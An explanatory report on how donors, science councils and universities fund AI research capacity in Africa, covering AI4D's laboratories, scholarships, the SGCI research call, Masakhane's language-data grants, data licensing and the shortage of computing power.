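The AI4D Funders Collaborative connects donors but does not pool their money. FCDO, IDRC, Sida, the Gates Foundation, the German development ministry, Japan's aid agency and the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel each keep their own budget and rules. They exchange information and try to avoid paying twice for the same work. FCDO and IDRC have also compiled a database of the early-stage projects that IDRC, the Gates Foundation and the German and American aid agencies had each supported.

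Members can also choose to pay for complementary parts of a project, which the Collaborative calls co-funding, or to pool their money in joint funding. Interested members develop these plans in small groups, called sprints, on subjects such as local languages, computing power and agriculture. The largest result that FCDO reports is an £8 million investment by AI4D and the Gates Foundation in an African languages hub.

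The sums that the group announces overlap with AI4D's budget. In November 2023, IDRC put the wider collaboration at CAD 130 million over five years, including nearly CAD 70 million for AI4D through the partnership with FCDO. The Collaborative now gives its commitment as over USD 100 million, and adding that to the £63.6 million would count some of the money twice.

Such a group also has little power to keep its members from leaving. The American aid agency USAID belonged to the group and helped to fund work on computing power before the US government restructured the agency, and FCDO now describes USAID's involvement in the past tense. The teams counting on a donor's money bear most of the risk that it will leave. FCDO and IDRC removed AI4D's indicator for bringing funders together around a common approach, so the programme's yearly scores no longer measure how well funders coordinate.

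### African science councils as paymasters

The Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI) gives African public bodies a much larger role. It is a partnership of 20 national councils that fund research in their own countries. IDRC, FCDO, the Norwegian government and the British health foundation Wellcome are providing CAD 50 million for its third phase, which runs from 2026 to 2030, according to IDRC's *Building stronger science systems*.

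In July 2026, the initiative opened a competition in five fields, including AI and digital technologies. Innovation Bridge's *SGCI Multilateral Research Call 2026* gives the total as USD 12 million. A consortium needs at least three institutions from three participating countries and may have up to five. IDRC's *Supporting STISA 2034* sets the range at CAD 50,000 to CAD 300,000 for each member, so a consortium of three could receive between CAD 150,000 and CAD 900,000. If every consortium had three members and received the maximum, the USD 12 million would fund fewer than twenty consortia across all five fields.

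Few consortia will reach CAD 900,000, because each council sets its own ceiling. The University of Ghana's *Science Granting Councils Initiative in sub-Saharan Africa (SGCI)* (2026) gives a limit of 800,000 cedis for a Ghanaian member, and a South African member can receive at most 1.5 million rand. Both amounts are well below CAD 300,000. The councils also decide which fields to open. Ghana chose health and AI, whereas Malawi chose agriculture and energy, so a Malawian computer scientist cannot get money from the AI stream. ICTworks lists Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana and Tanzania among the countries whose researchers can. The AI stream funds applications, as well as skills and start-ups, but does not cover regulation.

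IDRC runs the competition, but each institution receives its money through its own national council. Unlike a lead institution in AI4D, the lead therefore does not control its partners' budgets and does not have to monitor accounts in other countries. But one council that pays late could delay a survey planned for three countries, and the lead would have no common budget from which to advance the money.

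No organisation outside Africa may receive funds from the call, directly or through a partner, a restriction that AI4D's 2025 call did not have. African institutions also have more influence over the agenda than they do in AI4D, because the councils choose the fields and the five themes come from the African Union's science strategy. The foreign donors still provide much of the money, and IDRC manages the first round of selection.

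### A German university with African partners

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, supports a single project on AI governance in Africa with €1,873,314 over four years. Dennis Redeker, a political scientist at the University of Bremen, leads the project. Media Rights Agenda's *University of Bremen Leads Collaboration with MRA, 2 Other CSOs* names as partners Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria, the Media Foundation for West Africa in Ghana, and the Association for Progressive Communications, which has its headquarters in South Africa. The Volkswagen Foundation's *New 'Change!' Projects Use Research to Shape Change* lists a representative in Barcelona for the association.

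The partners want African countries to have more say in the rules for AI. They plan to analyse charters of fundamental rights, run surveys in several countries and set up forums on digital policy. Workshops with civil society groups across the continent will help produce the findings, according to *New transdisciplinary project on AI governance in Africa (AI PAN-AFRICANISM)*, a notice from ZeMKI, Redeker's research centre.

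African organisations share in the research but do not control the money. In its rules for a later round of the same scheme, *Change! Fellowships* (2026), the Volkswagen Foundation expects partners to work as equals from the choice of the research question onwards. But the applicant must be a researcher at a German institution, and that institution must manage all the costs, including those of its partners abroad.

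The rules also limit overheads more tightly for partners outside universities. A university may add up to 10 per cent to its own project costs. These partners may also claim up to 10 per cent for administration, but no more than €12,000. Even if each partner could claim that amount separately, it would be only 4 per cent of a €300,000 budget. The partner would have to meet any further administrative costs from other income.

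These terms suit the foundation's aim of developing researchers in Germany who can work with people outside universities, but they make the scheme a weak way to build research institutions in Africa. No African university is among the named partners, and people in Bremen will gain the experience of managing a grant of nearly €1.9 million. The project may still influence African policy through its partners, who know the region's governments and media far better than a German university does.

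The table compares the four arrangements. The entries on risk are partly inferences from the rules, because the funders seldom state who would bear the loss if something went wrong.

| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | Who holds the budget | Who carries the main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4D, phase two | FCDO and IDRC choose themes; teams choose questions within them | IDRC, then the lead institution or hub | The lead for its sub-grantees; grantees for exchange rates |
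| Funders Collaborative | Donors, in small groups | Each donor separately | Grantees, if a donor leaves |
| SGCI call, 2026 | The African Union's strategy and national councils set fields; teams choose questions | National councils, then each institution | Each institution for its own money; the whole consortium if one council pays late |
| Volkswagen project | Bremen and its partners | University of Bremen | Bremen for the accounts; partners for administrative costs above the cap |

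### Too few institutions for the money

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money that an institution can spend well with its existing staff and systems. FCDO lists a shortage of this capacity in Africa among AI4D's risks. It fears that as more donors fund work on African languages and computing power, they will overwhelm a "relatively small number of institutions".

AI4D's own budget adds to the pressure. FCDO had paid out £6.46 million by AI4D's first review in April 2025. To spend the full £53 million by March 2029, it would have to pay an average of about £11.6 million a year over the remaining four years, about 80 per cent more than in the first year. Part of the increase is for Asia, but African grantees can expect larger sums too.

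The Responsible AI Lab at KNUST shows how quickly funding becomes concentrated in one place. It is one of AI4D's laboratories and received a further AI4D grant to coordinate the others. The French embassy in Ghana gave it €1.03 million, FCDO's office in Ghana is paying for more of its policy work, and it has run projects with Google. The university also has the mosquito project through AI4PEP. Each donor had good reason to choose a team with a record of results. Together, however, the donors have made the same people responsible for research, teaching, government advice and a network of laboratories in 11 countries, and all of them now depend on how well those people handle the workload.

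AI4D's targets encourage this. The programme counts additional funding for the projects it supports as a success, and FCDO cites the French grant as evidence of good value for money. This is partly fair, since other donors' interest suggests that they trust the laboratory. But the funding counts as a success whether it goes to an institution with room to grow or to one that is already overstretched.

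In 2025, IDRC was considering routing the money through one or more larger intermediary organisations while helping African institutions improve their financial management. This could get funds to good researchers whose universities would fail a financial check, but it would add another step between donor and researcher. If an intermediary kept 10 per cent before passing the money to the hub, the £52 in the right-hand column of the earlier table would fall to about £47. An intermediary from outside Africa would also gain the management experience that African institutions need, unless its contract required it to hand over the work by a set date.

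IDRC's existing power to insist on a partner has the same advantage and weakness. A small institute can take part in a grant it could not manage alone, but it may never get the chance to show that it could manage one. A better test would be to give it a small grant first and increase the amount as its accounts and reports proved sound. The SGCI range, which starts at CAD 50,000, would allow this, although the call does not describe small grants as a step towards larger ones.

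The councils need help if they are to handle more money. In February 2026, IDRC's *The Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI) in sub-Saharan Africa call for proposals* (2026) invited bids to set up a Capacity Strengthening Hub. fundsforNGOs' *Call for Proposals* says the hub's work would include improving digital systems for managing grants, and gives a budget of up to CAD 500,000 over about two and a half years. Spread over 20 countries, that is at most about CAD 10,000 per country each year, and the total is at most 1 per cent of the initiative's CAD 50 million. The hub is to coordinate support but not deliver the training itself, so most of the money for improving the councils will have to come from elsewhere.

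### Paperwork before and after the grant

Research teams start applying long before they receive any money. The SGCI competition opened on 3 July 2026, and full proposals were due on 4 December. The University of Malawi lists 3 May 2027 as the expected approval date for awards, ten months after the competition opened. For the first round alone, a consortium had to submit four statements of up to 500 words, CVs from every country's team and a signed letter of commitment from each institution.

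Staff at the University of Cape Town (UCT) also needed the university's permission to apply. UCT's *Call for applications* required them to submit a draft budget four weeks before the deadline, send the application to a finance officer two weeks before it, and get all the documents to the contracts office one week before it. These steps protected the university from making promises it could not keep, but they took up four of the twelve weeks that applicants had to find partners and design a project.

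National rules add to the confusion. South Africa requires the consortium to include historically disadvantaged institutions, and makes small companies and charities pay for their own participation. Two Ghanaian universities gave their staff conflicting advice. The University of Ghana listed start-ups and other companies as eligible applicants, whereas KNUST's *SGCI Multilateral Research Call* restricted lead and co-applicants to universities and public research bodies. A member that receives the minimum of CAD 50,000 over three years has less than CAD 17,000 a year, so the staff time spent on such questions could use up a noticeable part of its grant.

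After the award, each recipient reports to its funder. A sub-grantee reports to its hub, the hub to IDRC, and IDRC to FCDO and the Canadian government. Teams in AI4D's 2025 call must also record results for the programme's indicators, monitor ethical risks, keep a data management plan and attend events with other grantees. A laboratory with several donors must meet similar requirements for each, usually with different forms and deadlines.

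Donors have good reasons to want these reports. IDRC has to account to Canadian taxpayers, and a hub that hands out public money without checking how it is spent risks fraud. But the volume of material has also caused trouble for IDRC. In the first year, grantees produced 19 working papers and conference papers against a target of 10, and FCDO noted that keeping track of the output had become difficult.

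IDRC has been designing a single monitoring form that records publications, datasets and downloads, and planned to test it with grantees before adopting it. The form should save work within AI4D. A laboratory with French, German and British funding would gain more if its donors all accepted the same report, and the Funders Collaborative is the obvious place for them to agree on one. The Collaborative's published list of activities includes sharing information and removing overlaps between grants, but not a shared reporting form.

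## University laboratories, scholarships and training

AI4D trains researchers mainly by paying public universities to set up AI laboratories. It also pays for doctoral scholarships and for mentors who advise teams building AI applications. A laboratory takes years to produce its first graduates, but a successful one leaves the university with a research group that can keep training people after the grant ends.

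### From a grant to a research group

AI4D (2021) offered two universities in sub-Saharan Africa, one English-speaking and one French-speaking, CAD 1 million each to run a laboratory for three years. Applicants had to be state-owned, get most of their income from government and be in a low- or lower-middle-income country, which ruled out South Africa. They had less than five weeks to submit an application of up to 4,000 words. Two IDRC officers and one from Sida ranked the applications.

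Public universities make attractive hosts because the government pays their lecturers even when donors aren't interested in AI. A grant can then pay for what the university lacks, such as equipment and places for master's and doctoral students. By supervising these students, lecturers gain experience running research, which helps the university take on more students later. Some graduates become lecturers, while others join companies or ministries that need AI specialists. AI4D also expected the laboratories to write courses, which a university can keep teaching at little extra cost.

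Each laboratory was supposed to bring computer scientists together with natural and social scientists to work on national or local priorities. Someone who can train a model to recognise a crop disease may not know which diseases cost farmers most, or whether farmers would trust advice from a phone. AI4D wanted companies to help develop applications and bring them into wider use. Working with companies and ministries gives students realistic problems and lets potential employers see what the students can do.

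The plan can fail if a university has no money to hire its own graduates, or does not reduce lecturers' teaching so that they have time to supervise students. AI4D asked applicants how they would keep the laboratory going after the three-year grant, but many students need more than three years to finish a doctorate.

### How many laboratories there are

AI4D gave the English-speaking place to a joint bid from two Tanzanian institutions, the University of Dodoma and the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development* lists two more laboratories from the first phase, CITADEL in Burkina Faso and the Responsible AI Lab in Ghana. The German development agency GIZ helped to fund the Ghanaian laboratory. The number of laboratories rose quickly in the second phase, but published counts differ.

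| Source | Laboratories | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI4D's call, 2021 | 2 | One English-speaking and one French-speaking university |
| IDRC, first phase | 3 | Tanzania, Burkina Faso and Ghana |
| FCDO, April 2025 | 12 | Eleven countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia, where the laboratories had not yet opened |
| AI4D's website | 10 | No list of countries beside the figure |

Britain was funding ten of the twelve laboratories that FCDO counted, and IDRC alone funded the other two, in Burkina Faso and Mali. The count of ten on AI4D's website could therefore exclude either the two laboratories without British funding or the two that had not opened.

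AI4D has agreed to fund about twelve laboratories, but most have not had funding long enough to take a student through a doctorate. The exact number is uncertain. In April 2025, FCDO listed twelve laboratories, including one in South Africa. That autumn, the backers of a new AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town presented it as the twelfth. The simplest explanation is that FCDO had counted the hub before its launch. If FCDO meant a different South African laboratory, the hub would be the thirteenth, unless another project had dropped out.

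The laboratory in Ghana coordinates a network through which the laboratories share experience. ACEIoT's *AI4D Labs Network Discusses Partnership for Inter-Lab Collaboration on AI* describes a one-day meeting at the University of Rwanda, which was setting up its own laboratory. Delegates from 11 countries discussed how their laboratories had contributed to research output and dealt with difficulties. A new laboratory can learn a good deal this way about buying equipment or designing a degree, but it still has to find its own supervisors.

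### The Responsible AI Lab in Ghana

In January 2022, KNUST's *A CAD $1 Million Grant Has Been Awarded* announced the founding grant for the university's Responsible AI Lab. IDRC's *Responsible artificial intelligence lab* puts the Canadian agency's contribution at CAD 550,800 over 32 months, so GIZ presumably paid most of the rest of the CAD 1 million. The dean of electrical and computer engineering assembled a team of eleven for the bid, including one sociologist. KNUST planned to offer new postgraduate programmes and short courses, and to share computing and training with institutions in Senegal, Cape Verde and the Gambia.

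Three years later the laboratory had more than 50 research fellows, eight doctoral candidates and six candidates for the MPhil, a master's degree by research. Its director, Jerry John Kponyo, gives these figures in the Responsible AI Lab's *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development (AI4SD) Project Unveiled*. The lab names eleven people in its core team, including an accountant, an operations coordinator and a communications officer, so most of the fellows are probably lecturers and associates with other duties.

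Five members of the founding team, including Kponyo, still hold leading posts, which is a good sign for a laboratory that depends on experienced supervisors. But Kponyo also leads the laboratory's largest known later project and contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy. It is unclear whether the research would continue without him.

Four doctoral students graduated in late 2025. The Responsible AI Lab's *Four RAIL PhD Scholars Graduate, Advancing Responsible AI in Critical Domains* describes their research:

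- Albert Dede developed ways to analyse medical images too large for ordinary methods.
- Amina Salifu trained models to tell native from non-native speakers of English, with a focus on Ghanaian accents.
- Matthew Cobbinah built models that turn one kind of medical scan into another, such as a CT scan into an MRI, and had radiologists check the results.
- Julius Adinkra forecast electricity demand in remote communities, to help planners avoid building the wrong size of grid.

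All four doctorates are in computer engineering. Their subjects suit Ghana's needs, but mixing disciplines seems to have influenced the choice of problems more than the training. At the Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL Launches Phase II of its Responsible AI Innovations*, a workshop in September 2024, an ethics consultant urged developers to work closely with social scientists. To fully meet AI4D's original aim, a laboratory would also have to train doctoral students in subjects such as law or sociology.

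A three-year grant is too short for a doctorate. If IDRC's 32 months began when KNUST announced the award, they ended around September 2024, more than a year before the four students graduated. Other funding supported the students until they finished. The Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL Showcases Transformative Impact at Ghana Digital Innovation Week 2025* credits GIZ with sponsoring all four, while FCDO profiles Salifu as an example of the people AI4D trains. Both donors have a fair claim, since one can pay for a student and the other for her laboratory, but adding up their figures would count her twice.

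The laboratory's projects have brought students into contact with government. The laboratory worked with Ghana's agriculture ministry and plant protection service on software to detect crop diseases, then used its own images for an online contest to build models that run offline on a phone. Another group planned to help GRIDCo, the national grid company, predict equipment failures. Seventeen researchers are working on devices for people with disabilities, including a wheelchair that detects obstacles. According to the Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL KNUST Celebrates MPhil Research Assistants*, two assistants finished their degrees while developing aids for people with visual impairments, including a smart cane.

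The French grant of €1.03 million, launched in January 2025, was about one and a half times the size of the founding grant. It covers agriculture, health, energy, education, inclusion and the damage from illegal mining. Amoh (2026) reports in *AI4SD Marks First Anniversary, showcases AI Innovation for Sustainable Dev’t in Ghana* that in its first year the project set up 14 school robotics clubs, ran coding courses for women at two technical universities and trained small companies. These activities may bring more young people into the field, but they cannot make up for a shortage of doctoral supervisors. A later agreement between KNUST and Université Paris-Saclay may do more to ease that shortage, because it provides for joint supervision as well as exchanges of students and staff.

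### Nineteen postgraduates

In the year to March 2025, AI4D supported 19 postgraduate students, 7 women and 12 men, against a target of 10. None had a disability. The programme spent £7.5 million that year, or nearly £400,000 per student, but this also paid for policy research, health applications and much else.

FCDO gives no separate spending figure for the laboratories, but the cost of the students can be roughly estimated from AI4D's scholarships, which pay a doctoral student up to USD 28,000. At that rate, 19 students would cost USD 532,000, or roughly £0.4 million, about a twentieth of the year's spending. AI4D could therefore probably support many more students if it could find enough qualified applicants and supervisors.

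The target was also very low, at less than one student per laboratory. The laboratory in Ghana alone had 14 research students in January 2025. FCDO does not define "supported", which could mean anything from a full scholarship to the use of a computer. If FCDO counted all 14 students in Ghana, the rest of the programme had only five. If it left out those with German funding, its figure understates how many people were studying in AI4D's laboratories.

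The programme also met its target of training 85 researchers and developers in gender equality and the inclusion of people with disabilities. FCDO found that participants were most interested when they could apply the training directly to their technical work. For instance, an engineer may pay more attention to a lesson on testing a speech model with women's voices than to a general talk on inclusion.

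### Scholarships and mentoring

The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a research institute in Kenya, runs AI4D's scholarships. In the first phase, it supported 27 doctoral students and four early-career academics. Students stayed at their own universities and took extra courses from several institutions. According to ACTS (2021), KNUST taught intellectual property, South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council taught gender, and the University of California taught ethics. ACTS taught students how to use research to influence policy.

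These scholarships can reach a good student at a university with no AI laboratory. They build less lasting capacity than a laboratory does, because the money goes to the student and her department may be no stronger after she graduates. They are also only partial, so a student without a salary or another grant may be unable to accept one.

In the second phase, ACTS reserved scholarships for groups that the first phase had reached less well. It invited people with disabilities to apply between November 2024 and January 2025 for four doctoral scholarships and three scholarships for early-career academics (ACTS, *AI4D Africa Scholarship*, 2024). Few women with disabilities responded. Nine days after that call closed, ACTS opened one for women, and it redesigned the selection to assess women and people with disabilities in a combined process (ACTS, *AI4D Scholarship*, 2025).

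The change may make it easier to fill the places, but it does not address why so few women with disabilities applied. ACTS's *AI4D Scholarships* restricts the women's doctoral awards to students already registered for a PhD and working on AI, and very few women with disabilities are likely to have reached that point. Supporting undergraduates or master's students could enlarge this group, though it would take years to produce a doctoral candidate. A combined process could also favour women without disabilities, who will probably outnumber applicants with disabilities, unless ACTS keeps some places for people with disabilities.

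ACTS's mentoring scheme is for people who have already built an AI application. In its first year it took on 13 teams from across Africa, working in health, education, agriculture and the environment. Mentors from an initiative of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, help the teams find risks such as bias before they offer their products to more people. One team built the Kenyan chatbot that informs young people about HIV. A wrong answer or a breach of privacy could harm its users.

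The scheme began with three tiers of mentoring. After feedback from a grantee, ACTS moved to a mix of two and three tiers to give mentors and teams more direct contact. FCDO planned to offer the laboratories a shorter version of the mentoring. It knew of no published research on how such mentoring works in Africa, and ACTS could help fill that gap by recording which faults the mentors found and whether the teams fixed them.

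### Conferences, courses and exchanges

Many African researchers get their start at the Deep Learning Indaba. More than 600 people, half of them women, attended the 2024 meeting in Dakar, where AI4D paid for translation to help French speakers take part. The Indaba has also inspired local events, called IndabaX, in many countries. At the Indaba, students can test their ideas on people outside their department, which can complement laboratory work but not replace thesis supervision. Salifu, for example, presented her work on accents in Dakar, and FCDO reports that it was judged among the best there.

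Meeting in Africa also avoids some of the visa problems that researchers face elsewhere. Orlic, Shawe-Taylor and Siminyu (2021), in *Outreach Programme to strengthen the AI4D Network*, cite a report that Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African AI researchers, and describe trouble attending NeurIPS, a leading AI conference held there. Their own IDRC-funded project was meant to pay for travel and a conference, but because of the pandemic they spent part of the money on 11 small research projects from the IndabaX community, chosen from 109 applications. The projects, on subjects from poultry disease to pneumonia, lasted less than six months, so they gave people research practice at low cost but could not replace a degree.

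Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is funding teaching on a much larger scale through a USD 1.1 million programme in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The programme aims to train more than 30,000 students in advanced AI, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The Fate Foundation, a Nigerian charity, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences run it in Nigeria, where it involves ten universities. It also trains lecturers and teaching assistants, and the organisers want universities to make the material a permanent part of their science and engineering degrees. Whitehead (2026), in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, reports the South African launch in November, with lecturers from five universities.

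If the whole sum pays for 30,000 students, it comes to about USD 37 each, so one doctoral scholarship at ACTS's maximum would pay for more than 750 of them. A short course can show a student how to use a model, whereas a doctorate should teach her to test whether it works well. Africa needs both, and large courses could give the laboratories more applicants to choose from, but funding undergraduate teaching does not by itself produce research supervisors.

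A yearly exchange between African and European universities is meant to link coursework, research and teaching. CoRE AI Africa–Europe's *Kujenga Akwaaba Framtid* describes a six-week course in the mathematics behind AI, which African women researchers wrote and now teach on seven campuses at once. Students use differential equations to model an epidemic and matrices to understand how Google ranked web pages. The best students can then spend two to three months on a supervised research project at a European university. The organisers expect former students to return as tutors and help write the next courses.

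The course attracted more than 1,200 applications in two weeks for about 30 places on each campus. More than 50 scholars have visited Europe since 2024. Training students to teach others is a sensible answer to the shortage of lecturers and costs far less than sending everyone abroad for a degree, but it works only if enough of those students return to teach.

The African Technology Policy Studies Network offers doctoral scholarships and postdoctoral fellowships in AI, with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York until September 2028. The fellowships can keep new doctoral graduates in research for a few years while a university finds the money for a permanent job.

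### Whether trained researchers stay

AI4D's indicators cover students only while they receive support, so the programme can report how many people it trained but not how many still do research in Africa three or five years later. The laboratory in Ghana has published the thesis subjects of its four doctoral graduates but not where they went to work. Even a complete record of four graduates would be only weak evidence of what to expect from the other laboratories.

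Beimnet Zenebe, who took part in the European exchange, is now doing a doctorate at the University of Limerick in Ireland. The exchange's organisers present this as a success, and it may well be one for her, but an African university has lost a doctoral student. She is still a coordinator of the African course, so she can contribute to teaching on the continent from abroad. IDRC lists Tegawendé Bissyandé as both a professor at the University of Luxembourg and director of the laboratory in Burkina Faso. A survey that recorded only where people live would count both researchers as lost to Africa.

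A programme's design probably affects how many graduates leave Africa. AI4D's laboratories and scholarships keep students at African universities until they graduate, so they can build contacts and research projects at home. A doctorate abroad gives better access to equipment and leading researchers, but also to foreign employers. Joint degrees are a compromise between the two. Coventry University in England awards joint doctorates with two South African universities, Stellenbosch and Walter Sisulu, and students have a supervisor at each institution. A useful study would compare where these graduates settle with where those who studied only in Africa or only in Europe do.

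The 27 doctoral students from ACTS's first phase would be a good group to trace because several years have passed since the scheme began. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a scholarship would help to show whether the scholarships changed their careers. The affiliations on their later papers would be an easy place to start, although this would miss anyone who left research for a company or ministry, including those in Africa.

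Njogu (2026) warns in *Making AI Work in African Universities* that universities that train researchers but cannot give them computing power risk losing them to institutions that can. She gives no figures for how many have left for this reason, but the warning is plausible because a graduate who has learned to train large models can do little with that skill at a university that lacks the machines to run them.

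## Language data and computing power

A graduate who knows how to build a speech recogniser still needs recordings and computers to train it. A model learns by comparing its guesses with examples that people have labelled, so it cannot learn to transcribe Acholi without transcribed recordings of Acholi. Researchers also have to train a model many times to find a design that works. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) estimates that a start-up in a G7 country can try a change to its model every 30 minutes, while an African one may wait up to six days. At six days per change, a student could try about 30 changes in six months. Students who lack both data and computing power can still do useful research, but only on topics that need little of either.

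Most developers start with text from the web, where African languages are scarce. Common Crawl is a free archive of billions of web pages, and only 0.057 per cent of them are in an African language, according to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026). The true share is probably higher, since the archive's language labels cover only 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages and pages in the rest can be mislabelled. Better labelling would recover some text, but many of these languages are spoken far more than they are written, so collecting data also means recording speakers.

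The shortage affects users as well as researchers. Chair (2026) warns in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* that systems that work well in English often do much worse in African languages, which is dangerous when someone asks for medical advice.

### Making a language dataset

A team first has to choose its languages. Nearly a billion of some 1.5 billion Africans speak one of about 50 major languages, according to Gwadabe and Taban in *From Data to Impact*. An hour of Hausa costs roughly as much to record as an hour of Tjwao, a small language of Zimbabwe, but can help far more people. A team that wants to reach the most people will therefore keep choosing the big languages, even though speakers of small ones have the least to start with.

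The next steps are getting consent and choosing what people should talk about. *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages* (George, Davis and colleagues, 2026) puts ethics and prompt design before the recruitment of speakers. Giving speakers a script saves transcription work because the team already knows what they will say, but people do not talk the way they read. Google's WAXAL, a speech dataset covering 27 African languages, used pictures to prompt natural speech, which then had to be transcribed.

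A team recording speech has to pay speakers and recruit people of different ages, sexes and dialects. If it recruits only students in the capital, the product may not work for farmers. Proper consent is harder to get from people who cannot read, so Masakhane, the African language technology network, offers a form that teams can adapt for spoken consent. Consent matters because a voice can identify the speaker, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.

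Transcription is usually the slowest step. Google Research's *WAXAL* reports 1,846 hours of transcribed speech in 19 of the languages, an average of about 97 hours each. If a transcriber needs six hours for every hour of speech, the whole set would take one person more than five years full-time. The work is slower when speakers switch languages mid-sentence or when a language has no settled spelling.

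To check labels, a team can give the same items to several people and measure how much more often they agree than they would by chance. The usual measure, kappa, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two people sort messages into positive, negative and neutral, agree on 80 per cent of them, and would agree on a third by guessing. Kappa is then about 0.7, where 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. A low score often means that the instructions were unclear. Having a second person label everything doubles the cost of labelling, so a team on a small budget may check only a sample.

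Finally, the team chooses a licence, writes documentation and finds a permanent place to store the files. All this takes time. Google began WAXAL in 2021 and took three years to develop it, which is also how long the grants that founded AI4D's first laboratories lasted. Masakhane (2026) reports that papers on datasets and labelling get few citations for the effort they take, so a lecturer who needs a promotion may do better to write about models.

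### The Masakhane African Languages Hub

The Masakhane network now gives out grants through its Hub. The Hub's funding includes £8 million from AI4D and the Gates Foundation, according to FCDO. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* names the Gates Foundation and British, Canadian and German donors. The two sums were nearly equal at early 2025 exchange rates, so they are probably the same money. Britain promised more in February 2026 but did not publish the amount, so the Hub's total budget is uncertain.

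Its target is also unclear. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) describes 40 languages and up to 700 million people, while Masakhane itself aims for more than 50 languages and a billion people by 2029. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports that the Hub's January 2026 call for proposals asked for combined image, text and speech data in 40 languages, but speech data in only 18. "Working in" a language could mean anything from a few hours of recordings to a reliable medical assistant. A target for hours of speech, or for the share of words a model gets wrong, would be easier to check.

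The Hub's first call, in 2025, attracted 93 applicants from 22 countries and led to four awards. The winners were still at the contract stage in January 2026, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*. A third call, LINGUA Africa, brought in Microsoft and Google.org alongside the Gates Foundation and offered up to USD 250,000 per project. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications, 85 per cent of them from Africa. About 3 per cent of all applications succeeded. The 26 awards total at most USD 6.5 million, and probably less, because the Hub offered some applicants computing time without cash.

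Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists five winners based outside Africa, three in the United States and one each in France and the United Arab Emirates. The other 81 per cent are in Africa, close to the share of applications that came from the continent, so there is no sign that the judges favoured outsiders. The projects cover more than 50 languages, including Tjwao and Tanzanian Sign Language, but five projects include Swahili. Makerere University in Uganda and Crails, an American company, will both collect medical speech in Luganda. They could save money by pooling their recordings if they agree on formats and licences early.

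By late 2026, the Hub's own public output was mostly guidance and software. Its labelling tool works offline on a phone and has keyboards for scripts such as Ge'ez, which Amharic uses. In May the Hub was looking for testers, and pilots were under way at universities in Kano, Nigeria, and Bahir Dar, Ethiopia. Masakhane planned to release a handbook on building datasets in five languages between July and September, but gave chapter authors until 15 December to submit final text, so any edition released on time would have been incomplete. The LINGUA Africa winners learned of their awards only in August, and most of their data is unlikely to appear before 2027.

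### Six datasets and 513 downloads

AI4D reported that its grantees produced six datasets in the year to March 2025, against a target of three, and that users downloaded datasets 513 times, against a target of 400. Three of the six came from the Responsible AI Lab in Ghana and cover English accents, crop diseases, and crops grown under solar panels. Two came from a health hub in Latin America, and these count towards the total even though the heading for this part of FCDO's scoring refers to data "built in Africa".

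FCDO classes one of the six datasets as a language dataset. It contains speech in English by people in Ghana. Each speaker read the same three scripts, which makes accents easy to compare, but a general speech recogniser would need a much wider vocabulary. The programme's main work on African languages had not yet started, so the year's results don't indicate how well it will go. None of the datasets dealt specifically with gender or disability.

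The Ghanaian laboratory's three datasets accounted for all 513 downloads, an average of 171 each. The downloads show that people could find the files and wanted to look at them. However, one person may have downloaded a file more than once, and 40 students downloading it for a class exercise would count as much as 40 research teams. The total also leaves out anyone who received a copy from a colleague. Papers that use the data, models trained on it and corrections from users would be better evidence of its value. AI4D's new reporting form could cover reuse as well as downloads.

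### Who owns and profits from the data

The person who makes a recording, not the speaker, generally owns the copyright. Melissa Omino, who directs a centre for intellectual property law at Strathmore University in Kenya, makes this point in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*. In the same article, Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria objects that communities end up paying for products built on data they created.

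WAXAL addresses part of the complaint. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, the African organisations that collected the speech keep ownership of it, and anyone may use it under an open licence. Ownership therefore brings recognition but little income, since a company can build a product on the data without paying. The data also belongs to the organisations rather than to the people they recorded.

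*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox* recommends two alternatives that would give communities more control. Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), people in Africa and other developing regions can use data freely, but users in richer countries are expected to give something back. Under the Esethu framework, commercial users from outside Africa pay for access, and the income funds further data collection. The Institute of African Digital Humanities already uses NOODL for its *Hausa-TTS-Dataset* (2026), which pairs recordings with text from various written sources, whose authors may have rights of their own.

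Both licences are hard to enforce. Outsiders can seldom tell which recordings were used to train a finished model, and a small institute can't easily sue a technology company. A company that dislikes the terms can use WAXAL instead. It is also unclear who should receive the money for a language like Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in several countries. Open licences let a start-up in Kano combine several datasets without a lawyer, though Google and Microsoft, which help to fund LINGUA Africa's open resources, can use the same data.

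Paying speakers fairly when they are recorded is the surest way to benefit them, because the payment doesn't depend on anyone's later profits. A licence fee makes most sense for a rare dataset that a company cannot replace. Comparing how often people reuse similar datasets under open and restricted licences would show how much the restrictions reduce reuse. Whether a community should be able to refuse a use that would benefit others is a value judgement.

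### The 5 per cent figure

Only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs, according to a guest post by Alexander Tsado and Celina Lee on the UN Development Programme (UNDP) website. Lee founded Zindi, a platform where data scientists compete to solve problems, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa. They, rather than the UNDP, analysed computing use among 11,000 Zindi members. About 1 per cent had graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, at their workplace, and another 4 per cent paid for GPUs over the internet. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

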